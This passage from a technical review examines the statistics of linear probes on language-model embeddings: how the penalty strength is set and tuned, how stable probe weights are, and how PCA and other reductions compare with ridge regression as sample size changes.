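The first term is small when every text's score has the right sign and is far from zero. The penalty does not apply to the intercept b. Unlike ridge regression, this problem has no formula for its solution, so software finds the minimum step by step.

Without the penalty, the loss has no minimum if a hyperplane separates the classes. When the weights and intercept classify every training text correctly, every y_i s_i is positive. Doubling the weights and intercept then doubles every y_i s_i, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. For a text with y_i s_i = 1, the loss is 0.313. Multiplying the weights and intercept by 5 reduces it to 0.0067, and multiplying them by 10 reduces it to 0.000045. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so the weights grow until the software reaches its iteration limit or the improvement falls below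 a set tolerance. The probe therefore depends partly on the stopping rule. With any positive λ, the penalty eventually grows faster than the loss falls, and the solution is finite as long as both classes are present.

Classes are often linearly separable in probing. Gao and colleagues standardised the embeddings from 28 layers for each of six datasets and fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide gap between classes. It reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. The count was lowest for CounterFact, a set of factual statements, at 22 of 28 layers, and highest for sarcastic headlines, at all 28. Some runs did not converge, but this could only make the counts too low, because zero training error proves that the classes are separable.

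They tried 100 values of λ and chose the one with the highest validation accuracy, breaking ties in favor of the stronger penalty. Compared with a fixed λ of 1/n, this tuning raised accuracy by 3.52 points on average over all layers, and by 3.08 points at the layer with the best validation accuracy. The next table gives test accuracy at that layer for each dataset, averaged over their six language models.

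| Dataset | Fixed λ = 1/n | Tuned λ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99.4% | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Sarcasm | 91.7% | 92.7% | +1.0 |
| STSA (sentiment) | 92.9% | 94.2% | +1.3 |
| CounterFact | 80.0% | 84.3% | +4.2 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 70.2% | 76.1% | +5.9 |
| Common | 67.1% | 73.4% | +6.3 |

Tuning λ matters most on the hard tasks. In the Cities data, the classes are so far apart that almost any λ gives a good hyperplane. For HateXplain, even the tuned probe misclassifies about a quarter of new texts, so a hyperplane that classifies every training text correctly has to fit many chance patterns in the sample.

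When labels are scarce, a single validation set is too small to choose λ reliably. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which had only 100 prompts for 8,192 dimensions, used nested cross-validation instead. It scored the probe on five folds and chose λ by a second cross-validation inside each training set.

### How software defines λ

Scikit-learn's logistic regression has no λ. It has a setting C, with a default value of 1, and minimises

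C Σ_i log(1 + e^(−y_i s_i)) + ½‖w‖².

Dividing this expression by nC does not move its minimum and gives the form used by Gao and colleagues, with λ = 1/(nC). So

C = 1/(nλ),

and a larger C means a weaker penalty. The fixed λ = 1/n in their comparison is C = 1, scikit-learn's default. The 3.5-point gain is therefore what a researcher would have gained in their experiments by tuning the penalty instead of accepting the default.

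The formula varies between sources. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) adds α‖w‖² to the average loss, without the factor of one half. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) reports using scikit-learn with C = 1, but gives the formula as the average loss plus ‖W‖²/(2C). As written, this penalty is n times stronger than the one scikit-learn applies. The R package glmnet uses the average loss plus a ridge penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², as do Gao and colleagues.

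| Formula | Loss | Penalty | Equivalent C in scikit-learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scikit-learn | C × total | ½‖w‖² | C |
| Gao and colleagues; glmnet | average | (λ/2)‖w‖² | 1/(nλ) |
| *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* | average | α‖w‖² | 1/(2nα) |
| *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, as printed | average | ‖W‖²/(2C) | C/n |

The difference between a total and an average loss also matters when a researcher refits the probe on more data. Gao and colleagues fitted the candidate probes on the training set, chose λ by accuracy on the validation set, and then refitted on both sets together. They multiplied λ by the size of the training set divided by the size of the combined set, about 0.8, which keeps nλ, and therefore C, constant. In the total-loss form, the penalty works like a prior belief about how large the weights are, and this belief should not become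 stronger just because there is more data. Reusing the same C in scikit-learn makes this adjustment automatically, but in glmnet the researcher has to rescale λ by hand. When n changes by a large factor, as it does along a learning curve, it is better to choose λ again at each size.

The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every column by 10 lets the probe make the same predictions with weights one tenth as large, so the same λ penalises them a hundred times less. A reported λ or C is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also say whether they standardised the columns. By default, glmnet standardises them and then converts the weights back to the original scale, whereas scikit-learn leaves the columns unchanged. For numerical outcomes, glmnet also rescales y, and according to its documentation, users should standardise y themselves before comparing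 results with other software.

### Why results on sensitivity to λ differ

Contrary to what Gao and colleagues found, Buckmann and Hill reported that with 10 and with 100 training examples, the accuracy of their probes hardly depended on λ, and the weakest penalty they tried gave the most accurate probes. They used this penalty throughout their main experiments.

Their weakest penalty was still very strong. They used glmnet's default list of 100 λ values, which depends on the data. For the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, the list starts at the smallest λ that sets every weight to zero. Ridge never sets weights exactly to zero, so glmnet uses the starting value for a mixed penalty that is one thousandth lasso, which is a thousand times the lasso's starting value. When n is below d, the list ends at one hundredth of its starting value.

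We can estimate where the list ends for two classes of equal size. Let r be the largest absolute correlation between any column of the embedding and the label coded as 0 and 1. The lasso's starting value is r/2, because the standard deviation of the label is one half. The ridge list therefore starts at 500r and ends at 5r. With 100 texts and 4,096 columns, r is unlikely to be below 0.4, since chance alone produces correlations of about that size. The weakest λ is then between 2 and 5, so C is between 0.002 and 0.005. By this estimate, the weakest penalty in Buckmann and Hill's experiment was 200 to 500 times as strong as scikit-learn's default.

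The two findings are compatible. Buckmann and Hill showed that accuracy changes little within a range of strong penalties. Gao and colleagues showed that tuning C between 0.0001 and 100 beats fixing it at 1. Buckmann and Hill's curves were highest at the weak end of their range, so the best penalty may have been weaker than any they tried. But they tried nothing close to C = 1, so their results don't show how well a probe would do with C = 1 or no penalty.

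In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), with 3,000 transcripts and standardised inputs, cross-validation over five values of C from 0.001 to 10 selected 0.01 or 0.1 whenever the inputs included hidden states. These penalties are 10 to 100 times as strong as the default, C = 1.

Accuracy is insensitive to λ over a wide range partly because the many low-variance directions of an embedding already act as a penalty. Wei and colleagues describe this with an effective penalty κ. If v_j is the variance along direction j among all possible texts, then on average ridge shrinks that direction by v_j/(v_j + κ), where κ solves

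n = λ/κ + Σ_j v_j/(v_j + κ).

Here λ is the penalty weight relative to the total squared error, as in the ridge formulas above. The variances of 4,096 standardised columns add up to 4,096. If ten directions share a variance of 3,096 and the remaining 4,086 share 1,000, then with n = 100, κ is 10.8 when λ is zero, 10.9 when λ is 10, 12.0 when λ is 100 and 21.9 when λ is 1,000. The probe behaves almost identically for every λ from 0 to 100. The many minor directions mean that the probe can fit each text's noise using differences peculiar to that text, which leaves the major directions less affected. The calculation is for squared error, so it is only a guide for logistic probes.

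Increasing an already very strong penalty also changes accuracy little. As λ grows, the weight vector of a logistic probe shrinks and its direction settles on the difference between the two class means. Accuracy depends on the vector's direction and the cut-off, not on its length, so if the classes are about equal in size, accuracy levels off, though this can happen below the best value. Gao and colleagues included a classifier based only on the difference between class means, without standardising the columns, and it scored 3.96 points below the tuned probe at the best layer.

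Sensitivity to λ thus depends on the task and the range. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied C from 0.001 to 10 for probes that detect hallucinations in language models, and AUROC changed by at most 0.8%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested probes on a transformer for tabular data, and mean accuracy at C = 1 was within 0.012 of accuracy at C = 0.1 and C = 10 in every layer. The curve can't be assumed to be this flat for a new dataset, but checking takes little compute. If the best λ is at either end of the range, the range was too narrow.

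### Good predictions and stable weights

Some researchers also use a probe's weights, for example to steer a model by adding the weight vector to its hidden states. This requires the vector's direction to be reproducible, which good predictions do not guarantee.

Gao and colleagues tested reproducibility by deleting a random 20% of the labelled texts and refitting the probe, 20 times for each layer. They measured the absolute cosine similarity between each pair of weight vectors and averaged it over pairs and layers. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median was 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the probe with fixed λ = 1/n. The tuned probe was more stable in 15 of the 18. Differences between class means were even more stable, but they classified new texts less accurately.

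Any two of the reduced training sets share about 80% of their texts, so probes from two entirely separate samples would differ more. Gao and colleagues also analysed separate samples in theory, with embeddings that vary equally in all directions. They split the weight vector into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is noise and points in unrelated directions in the two samples, so the cosine between the two probes is about

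α²/(α² + σ²).

If α equals σ, half of each probe's squared length is noise and the cosine is 0.5. Each probe's score still has the same sign as the true score for 75% of new texts, compared with 50% by chance. If α is three times σ, the cosine is 0.9 and the signs agree for 90% of new texts.

Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, which widens the gap between prediction and stability. Two probes can have very different weights along directions in which the texts barely vary and still give nearly identical scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore compares probes with a cosine that weights each direction by its variance,

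w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test embeddings. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes for one kind of truthfulness worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The embeddings had 8,192 dimensions, but their variance was concentrated in fewer than 100. A low ordinary cosine is thus weak evidence that two probes detect different things. It remains a problem for steering, which adds the whole vector, including the parts that have no effect on the probe's scores.

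A probe's weight vector need not point from one class towards the other, even if it is stable. Suppose that one coordinate contains the signal plus some noise and a second coordinate contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), while the class means differ only along (1, 0). *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measured both the direction and the stability of the weights in 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers computed how each coordinate varies with the probe's score, which gave almost the same vector as the difference between class means. The median cosine between this vector and the probe's weights was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. They also fitted each probe five times on overlapping data. The median cosine between the two least similar weight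 vectors was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen. The same comparison gave 0.99 for the difference between class means, which they used as their direction.

More labelled examples make the direction more stable, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found for probes on image and tabular networks. But more data does not remove the dependence on λ when the classes remain separable. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a logistic probe for truthfulness on Gemma 2 9B and found that its training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 from C = 0.01 to no penalty. The weights differed across this range, so the features the probe relied on depended on the choice of C. The researchers left this probe out of their main analysis for that reason, even though it classified well.

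## Reducing the number of embedding dimensions before fitting

A penalty limits how strongly a probe can use each direction of the embedding. Another way to keep a probe from fitting noise is to shorten the embeddings first, say from 4,096 numbers per text to 50. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the texts differ most and discards the rest. A probe fitted after PCA is more accurate than a well-tuned ridge probe only if the label depends mostly on those directions and there are enough texts to find them.

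### PCA step by step

PCA starts by subtracting the mean embedding μ from every row of the table. It then computes the singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ, the same one that describes ridge regression, and keeps the first k columns of V, which we can call V_k. Each text's new, shorter embedding is

z = V_kᵀ(x − μ),

and its k entries are the text's scores on the first k principal components. The researcher fits the probe to these scores and applies the same μ and V_k to every later text.

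A linear probe fitted to the k components is still a linear probe on the original embedding. A probe with weights a on the components has weights w = V_k a on the original dimensions, and its intercept changes by −w·μ. The converted weight vector lies in the span of the k retained directions. Yao and colleagues trained their probes on 64 components and used this conversion to compare probes from different datasets, each with its own PCA.

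After centring, the embeddings of n texts span at most n − 1 dimensions, so PCA on 100 texts yields at most 99 components. A ridge probe fitted on all 99 makes exactly the same predictions as one fitted on all 4,096 embedding columns with the same λ, because PCA only rotates the axes. PCA changes a ridge probe's predictions only when the researcher drops components or rescales them.

### Hard cutoff or gradual shrinkage

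Principal component regression fits an unpenalised regression to the first k principal components and ignores the rest. Ridge regression keeps all the components but shrinks the coefficients more for those with lower variance.

To see what each method costs, suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of the components plus noise with variance σ². Let component j have variance v_j and true weight β_j. Keeping the component adds σ²/n to the expected squared error at the training texts' embeddings, however little the texts vary along it. Dropping it adds v_jβ_j², the outcome variance it accounts for. It is therefore worth keeping if

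v_jβ_j² > σ²/n.

PCA ranks components by v_j without using β_j, so it will drop a low-variance component too early if that component has a large weight.

The best shrinkage factor for component j is v_jβ_j²/(v_jβ_j² + σ²/n), where v_j is the component's variance, β_j is its true coefficient, σ² is the noise variance and n is the sample size. Ridge applies this factor to every component if all the β_j² equal the same value β² and the penalty λ is σ²/β². Ridge therefore suits labels that depend a little on every component, while PCA suits labels that depend only on the components with the most variance.

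The table shows how much this can matter in an example with 100 texts, a noise variance of 1 and 50 directions, five with variance 4 and 45 with variance 0.25. The signal has a total variance of 5 in each row, and ridge uses the best λ for that row. The entries are expected squared errors at the training texts' embeddings, excluding noise in the outcomes.

| Where the signal is | Ridge | PCA, k = 5 | All 50 directions, no penalty |
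|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the five strong directions | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights on all 50 | 0.41 | 1.85 | 0.50 |
| Only in the 45 weak directions | 0.46 | 5.05 | 0.50 |

PCA does better by 0.10 when its assumption holds, but does worse by 4.59 when the signal lies entirely in the directions it dropped. Ridge's result is always close to the best one.

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether low-variance components usually matter, as Green and Romanov (2024) recount in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*. Mosteller and Tukey thought such components were unlikely to matter, since nature "can be tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe disagreed and gave real datasets as counterexamples.

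Xu and Hsu (2019), in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*, analysed the average case. They assumed normally distributed inputs, a known covariance matrix and true weights drawn at random with no preference for any direction. When k is below n, the expected squared error on new data is approximately

(σ² + variance of the omitted signal) × n/(n − k).

The omitted signal acts as extra noise because it is unrelated to the components that remain. Suppose n is 100, σ² is 1, and the omitted signal has variance 0.5 at k = 10 and 0.1 at k = 50. The error is then 1.67 at k = 10 and 2.20 at k = 50, so the 40 extra components increase the error more than they reduce it. At k = 90 the multiplier is 10.

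As k grows past n, the error falls again if the researcher uses the smallest weights that fit the data. Without noise, using every direction beats the best k below n. With noise, this is still true if the variance of the jth-ranked direction falls more slowly than 1/j. If it falls faster, a k below n is better.

The variances of language-model embeddings seem to fall faster than 1/j. If they fell exactly as 1/j, the first ten of 4,096 directions would account for 33% of the total. Buckmann and Hill found that the first ten accounted for 58% to 79% across their datasets (median 63%) when the prompt included a question about the text, and 24% to 50% (median 39%) when it didn't. This favours a small k over unpenalised regression on all the dimensions, but it doesn't favour PCA over ridge, because Xu and Hsu's analysis did not include a tuned penalty.

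### Components estimated from too few texts

In practice, nobody knows the true covariance matrix, and PCA has to estimate the directions from a sample. Green and Romanov worked out the consequences when n and d are both large. In their simplest model with structure, one direction has variance τ and all others have variance 1. The squared cosine between the true direction and the first estimated component is then

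[1 − γ/(τ − 1)²]/[1 + γ/(τ − 1)], with γ = d/n,

as long as τ is above 1 + √γ. Below that threshold, the first component has nothing to do with the true direction. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 texts, the threshold is 7.4.

The next table applies their formulas to d = 4,096 and τ = 20. A squared cosine of 1 means that PCA found the direction exactly.

| Texts used for PCA | Squared cosine | Variance of those texts along the component | Variance of new texts along it |
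|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 63 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 24 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 20 | 20 |

With 100 texts, the component mostly reflects chance variation in the sample. The 100 texts vary ten times as much along it as new texts do. The other components have sample variances between about 29 and 55, although the true variance in all those directions is 1, so even the strong direction barely stands out. Real embeddings have many strong directions, and the variance in their other directions is less even, but the same problem occurs. PCA needs many texts, but they can be unlabelled.

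Green and Romanov also compared principal component regression with ridge, tuning both optimally. When all directions have equal variance, ridge is always better. When the outcome depends only on one strong direction, principal component regression is better if τ is large enough. In a time-series model, principal component regression was somewhat better when the signal was in the largest components, and ridge was somewhat better when it was in the smallest.

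They also warn against the common shortcut of plotting the variance of each component and keeping only the components before the curve flattens. Even if no single later component aligns noticeably with the true direction, a large group of them together can. A regression can use this, so discarding them all may make the fit worse.

In *Calibrated Principal Component Regression*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise. They split the labelled data in half and fit a regression on the principal components in one half. In the other half, they fit a regression on all the original dimensions, penalizing the weights' distance from the first fit's weights rather than from zero. They then swap the halves and average the two results. A direction that PCA dropped can therefore still affect the probe if the data support it.

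They tested this on frozen embeddings from an image model, with 768 to 1,536 dimensions, seven classes, fewer than 500 labelled images and a fifth of the training labels deliberately changed. Logistic regression on the full embeddings was 90.2% to 93.2% accurate, depending on the size of the image model. Eight principal components gave 86.9% to 92.3%, and the calibrated version gave 92.9% to 96.3%. The lower accuracy with plain PCA may be due to the choice of eight components, since they tried no other number. For both PCA methods, they also computed the components from all the available images, apparently including the test images, which the ordinary logistic regression could not use.

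*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compared 100 PCA components with full embeddings. For one kind of probe, scores differed by at most 0.006 in twelve comparisons. For another, the full embeddings scored up to 0.017 higher. Several scores were perfect, so those comparisons could not show a benefit from either method. The paper uses PCA mainly to save memory and computing time.

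### Other reduction methods

Ganesan and colleagues compared PCA with four other ways of reducing RoBERTa's 768 dimensions to 128.

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the table of embeddings by the product of two smaller tables whose entries are all zero or positive. Each text is then a sum of parts that can't cancel each other out. Embeddings contain negative numbers, so they have to be shifted or otherwise transformed first.

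Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden factors produce the correlations between columns, and that each column also has its own noise. PCA has no separate term for this noise, so one very noisy column can largely determine a component.

Another approach is to remove the top components, which ordinary PCA keeps. In tables of word vectors, nearly all words share the mean and the few strongest directions, so subtracting them makes the remaining differences clearer. Ganesan and colleagues combined this approach with PCA, removing one component for every hundred dimensions.

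An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The paper's autoencoder went from 768 numbers to 448 to 128, then back through 448 to 768, with about 800,000 weights in total. Unlike the other methods, it can learn curved relationships.

The team learned the reductions without labels, using data from 56,764 people for the Facebook tasks, 9,217 for the essays and 496 for suicide risk. In the table, the score before each slash is for n = 100 and the score after it is for n = 500.

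| Outcome | All 768 | PCA | Autoencoder | Non-negative factorisation | Factor analysis | PCA, top components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.649 / 0.737 | 0.650 / 0.729 | 0.654 / 0.725 | 0.589 / 0.700 | 0.534 / 0.713 | 0.517 / 0.707 |
| Gender, Facebook | 0.753 / 0.830 | 0.747 / 0.821 | 0.744 / 0.820 | 0.712 / 0.802 | 0.722 / 0.819 | 0.715 / 0.814 |
| Gender, essays | 0.788 / 0.859 | 0.777 / 0.856 | 0.782 / 0.843 | 0.761 / 0.852 | 0.729 / 0.849 | 0.729 / 0.849 |
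| Extraversion | 0.167 / 0.331 | 0.189 / 0.346 | 0.188 / 0.340 | 0.123 / 0.283 | 0.171 / 0.322 | 0.173 / 0.317 |
| Openness | 0.213 / 0.382 | 0.248 / 0.384 | 0.263 / 0.394 | 0.203 / 0.361 | 0.183 / 0.361 | 0.176 / 0.349 |
| Social adjustment | 0.443 / 0.519 | 0.466 / 0.514 | 0.447 / 0.485 | 0.455 / 0.490 | 0.210 / 0.400 | 0.183 / 0.337 |
| Suicide risk | 0.381 / 0.447 | 0.392 / 0.416 | 0.367 / 0.409 | 0.363 / 0.432 | 0.360 / 0.415 | 0.358 / 0.415 |

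PCA was the best of the five reductions in nine of the 14 comparisons, and the autoencoder was usually close behind. PCA beat the full embeddings on five of seven outcomes at n = 100 but only two of seven at n = 500. Most of these gaps are under 0.03, so they are only weak evidence for using PCA with small samples. The results are also limited to k = 128, and a different k may work better for a given n.

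Removing the top components lowered the score most for social adjustment, from 0.466 to 0.183 at n = 100. These components evidently contain much of what a probe can learn about this outcome from the essays. Non-negative factorisation had larger errors than PCA mainly for people whose messages averaged more than about 55 words.

Ganesan and colleagues then relearned the PCA and autoencoder reductions from only 500 people's data. PCA scores changed by at most 0.011, except for social adjustment at n = 100, which fell from 0.466 to 0.412. Autoencoder scores fell by up to 0.038, and PCA now beat the autoencoder in 13 of 14 comparisons. One would expect this from a network with 800,000 weights and only 500 training examples.

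However, 500 people is five times as many as the 100 whose labels the probe used, so the experiment doesn't show how well PCA works when the 100 labelled people are the only data. PCA could not have produced 128 components from only 100 people.

### Where to learn the reduction

A researcher can learn the components from separate unlabelled texts, from the training set, or from all the data, including the test texts. The choice affects what the test score means.

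If the reduction is fitted on separate unlabelled texts, it is fixed before the labelled data are used, as the language model is. The test score then estimates how well a probe trained on n labelled texts will do with this reduction. It does not estimate how well a probe would do if those n texts were the only ones available. Ganesan and colleagues' Facebook results use a reduction fitted on separate texts. The unlabelled texts should resemble the task's texts, because the main directions of variation in news articles may not be the main ones in tweets.

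If the researcher learns the components only from the training texts, the test score evaluates the whole procedure, including the PCA. This requires repeating the PCA on the training part of every cross-validation fold, and on every bootstrap resample if the goal is to measure the performance achievable with n texts alone. For the essays, Ganesan and colleagues learned the reduction once from the pool of 9,217 and then drew samples of labelled pupils. The test essays were separate, so the score at n = 100 is a fair estimate for a study with 100 labelled essays and about 9,000 unlabelled ones.

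Including the test texts when fitting PCA can bias the estimated error, although many researchers consider it harmless because PCA doesn't see the labels. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, examined selecting columns by variance, rescaling columns and merging rare categories. They found that doing any of these on all the data could make the estimated error too low or too high. The size and direction of the bias depended on the data, the preprocessing, the regression method and the sample sizes. Of 20 papers they examined from *Science* that used cross-validated prediction, seven had preprocessing of this kind, including one that used PCA. They also cite an earlier study of gene data in which PCA on all the data made the results look too good.

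The variances in the earlier table suggest why. Components learned from a small sample partly fit the peculiarities of its texts, so those texts vary more along the components than new texts do. If the sample includes the test texts, they will be spread out like the training texts, and a probe that works on them may do worse on new texts. The effect should be small when there are far more texts than components. *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (2026), which relates embeddings to brain activity, learned 50 components from all 12,200 distinct words in its data before cross-validating its ridge probes. The bias there is probably slight, but only a rerun with PCA fitted only on the training texts in each fold could confirm this.

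Including the test texts when fitting PCA is right only if the texts the probe will label are already available. Suppose a historian has an archive of 5,000 letters, labels 200 and wants a probe to label the other 4,800. PCA can use all 5,000 letters, and a test score computed on some of the 200 labelled letters then reflects how the historian will use the probe. The score does not apply to letters from another archive.

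Buckmann and Hill also fitted PCA to all their data points, so their results on the number of components apply to cases where the texts to be classified are already available.

### Scaling the components

After PCA, the first component may have a variance thousands of times that of the fiftieth. Some researchers, often out of habit, divide each component by its standard deviation so that all have a variance of 1. This removes the main protection a ridge penalty offers against overfitting, which is that it shrinks the coefficients of low-variance components more.

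Without scaling, the probe needs a large weight to use a weak component, and the penalty discourages large weights. Scaling removes this disadvantage. If the researcher learned the components from the n training texts, a ridge probe multiplies every scaled component's contribution by the same factor, n/(n + λ). The table shows the factors for four components when n is 100 and λ is 10.

| Variance of component | Ridge, unscaled | PCA, k = 2, no penalty | PCA, k = 2, then ridge, unscaled | Ridge, all scaled to variance 1 |
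|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0 | 0 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0.909 |

In the last column, changing λ only scales the predictions around their mean, which leaves Pearson's r unchanged. The number of components is then the only control on overfitting. A logistic probe has no such exact formula, but its penalty likewise no longer shrinks weak components more than strong ones.

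Buckmann and Hill found that, with small training samples, a few components matched the accuracy of the full embedding and sometimes slightly exceeded it. In some datasets, accuracy fell when they used many components. When they scaled the components to unit variance, the fall started with fewer components and was much more pronounced, so they left the components unscaled in their main analysis.

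In one application, a probe trained on 30 financial phrases with ten unscaled principal components matched GPT-4's accuracy of 0.82. The standard probe on all 4,096 dimensions reached 0.77 with 30 examples. However, the ten-component probe also had a much weaker penalty (λ = 0.01), so PCA may not explain the whole difference. With a large training set, the ten-component probe scored one point below the standard probe.

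Software can scale principal components without the user noticing. By default, glmnet standardises its inputs, so the user has to switch this off to keep the components' original scale. In scikit-learn, PCA leaves the components unscaled unless the user asks for whitening, but standardising them after PCA has the same effect as whitening.

Scaling may also explain part of factor analysis's poor results at n = 100. Programs usually return factors with variances close to 1, which would remove the differences in penalty between strong and weak factors. Ganesan and colleagues did not test this.

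Standardising the original columns before PCA is a different step and often a sensible one. If one of 4,096 columns has a variance of 1,000 and the others have a variance of 1, that column accounts for about a fifth of the total variance, and the first component will be nearly a copy of it. Gao and colleagues standardised the original dimensions in *RAPTOR* partly to keep a few such columns from dominating the choice of penalty. They did not use PCA, but the same reasoning applies to it.

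### Chance separation and selecting original dimensions

Buckmann and Hill explain the harm from scaling by arguing that, in a very small sample, some dimensions separate two classes by chance. With m examples per class, the expected number of such dimensions is 2(m!)²/(2m)! times the total number of dimensions, so it is much lower for 50 components than for the full embedding.

| Examples per class | Expected number among 4,096 dimensions | Expected number among 50 components |
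|---|---|---|
| 3 | 410 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 117 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.008 |

With 50 components, the expected number of dimensions that can mislead the probe is above 1 only when there are four or fewer examples per class. PCA therefore leaves fewer such dimensions.

A ridge probe on the full embedding nevertheless works well with so few examples. Buckmann and Hill attribute this to the strong correlations between the original dimensions. Ridge spreads its weight over many correlated columns that carry the same signal, so a single column that separates the classes by chance has little influence. Principal components are uncorrelated, and most explain little variance and are barely related to the label. When one of them happens to match the labels, ridge has no similar components to spread the weight over. Without scaling, the penalty keeps that weight small,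 but with scaling it can be as large as the weight on a useful component.

The lasso selects some of the original dimensions, rather than building new ones, by setting many weights to exactly zero. Buckmann and Hill used it to choose a limited number of the 4,096 dimensions and then fitted an unpenalised regression to those, so that the lasso's shrinkage did not affect the final weights. With small training samples, this was generally less accurate than ridge. That fits the counting argument, because a method that searches for a few predictive dimensions is likely to pick some that match the labels only by chance. With larger samples, the lasso often nearly or fully matched ridge, in many cases with fewer than five dimensions. It did worse when the prompt had no question about the text.

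Five of the 4,096 dimensions can be enough, but the others may also contain the information. When dimensions are strongly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one and drop its near-duplicates, and it could keep a different one if fitted to another sample.

Sparse autoencoders provide a different set of dimensions to select from. They turn an embedding into a much longer vector of up to a million entries, nearly all zero, in the hope that each entry stands for a recognisable concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, kept the 16 or 128 entries that differed most between the two classes and trained logistic probes on them, using 113 datasets and training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose between these probes and five ordinary methods, including penalised logistic regression on the full embedding and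 unpenalised logistic regression on principal components. Adding the sparse-autoencoder probes to the five methods did not improve the average test score at any sample size.

Selecting dimensions by lasso or by class differences uses the labels, so doing it on all the data biases the score far more than fitting PCA on all the data does. With 100 texts and 4,096 columns of pure noise, some columns will correlate with the labels by chance in both the training and test texts, and a probe on those columns will appear to work on the test set. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this when choosing the penalty for its probes. It selects up to 100 features by how much information they carry about the label, and repeats both the selection and the standardisation on the training part of each of five folds.

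## How many reduced dimensions a given sample supports

A researcher who shortens embeddings with PCA has to choose k, the number of components to keep. Keeping too few loses part of the signal, and keeping too many can let the probe fit noise. A larger sample lets the probe estimate more weights reliably, so the best k should rise with the sample size n, and in most experiments it does. Published values of the best k run from 16 to 768, partly because researchers measured it differently. The score tends to change little over a wide range of k, so the exact choice often matters less than the penalty strength.

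### First k to peak

Ganesan and colleagues introduced a measure called "first k to peak", where k is the number of components kept from the embedding. They tried 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 components, as well as the full 768-dimensional embedding. For each outcome and sample size, they drew ten training sets from the pool, trained a probe on each set at every k, and averaged the ten test scores for each k.

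Let m(k) be the mean score at k, and let k* be the value of k with the highest mean. First k to peak is the smallest tested k for which

m(k) ≥ m(k*) − c·s/√R,

where R is the number of training sets, s is the standard deviation of the scores at k*, and c is about 2 for a 95% confidence interval. In words, it is the smallest k whose mean score lies within the confidence interval of the best one.

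The team grouped the seven outcomes into demographics (age and the two gender tasks), personality (extraversion and openness) and mental health (social adjustment and suicide risk). The table gives the median for each group.

| Outcomes | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 16 | 128 | 512 | 768 | 768 | 768 | 768 | 768 |
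| Personality | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 90 | 90 | 181 | 181 |
| Mental health | 16 | 22 | 45 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

A value of 768 means that no reduced version, even the one with 512 components, came close enough to the best score. A value of 16 is only an upper limit, because 16 was the smallest number tested.

The k values of 22, 45, 90 and 181 are medians for groups of two outcomes, and none of them was itself tested. Each is the midpoint between the two outcomes' k values on a logarithmic scale. The midpoint of 16 and 32 is √(16 × 32) = 22.6, which the table rounds down to 22. The other three medians could each come from more than one pair. A median of 45 fits 32 and 64 or 16 and 128, and 181 fits 128 and 256 or 64 and 512. The two personality outcomes could therefore need very different numbers of components at n = 5,000.

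The mental-health row stops rising at n = 500, but this is weak evidence that 64 components are enough for any sample size. The pool for suicide risk has only 496 people, so larger samples for that outcome mostly repeat people already in the smaller ones.

Ganesan and colleagues suggest that other researchers use these numbers as recommendations for their own type of outcome and sample size. This would help a study with 200 participants, which can't run such an experiment itself. But the table doesn't show how much the score would drop with a different k.

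### What the reduction gains in score

We can estimate this by comparing PCA at k = 128 with the full RoBERTa embeddings. The next table gives the PCA score minus the full-embedding score, so a positive number means PCA scored higher. The team learned the PCA components either from all the available texts or from the texts of only 500 people. For suicide risk these two options are the same, because the pool has fewer than 500 people.

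| Outcome | n = 100, all texts | n = 100, 500 people | n = 500, all texts | n = 500, 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.001 | −0.005 | −0.008 | −0.011 |
| Gender, Facebook | −0.006 | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.011 |
| Gender, essays | −0.011 | 0.000 | −0.003 | −0.009 |
| Extraversion | +0.022 | +0.019 | +0.015 | +0.013 |
| Openness | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.002 | 0.000 |
| Social adjustment | +0.023 | −0.031 | −0.005 | −0.010 |
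| Suicide risk | +0.011 | +0.011 | −0.031 | −0.031 |

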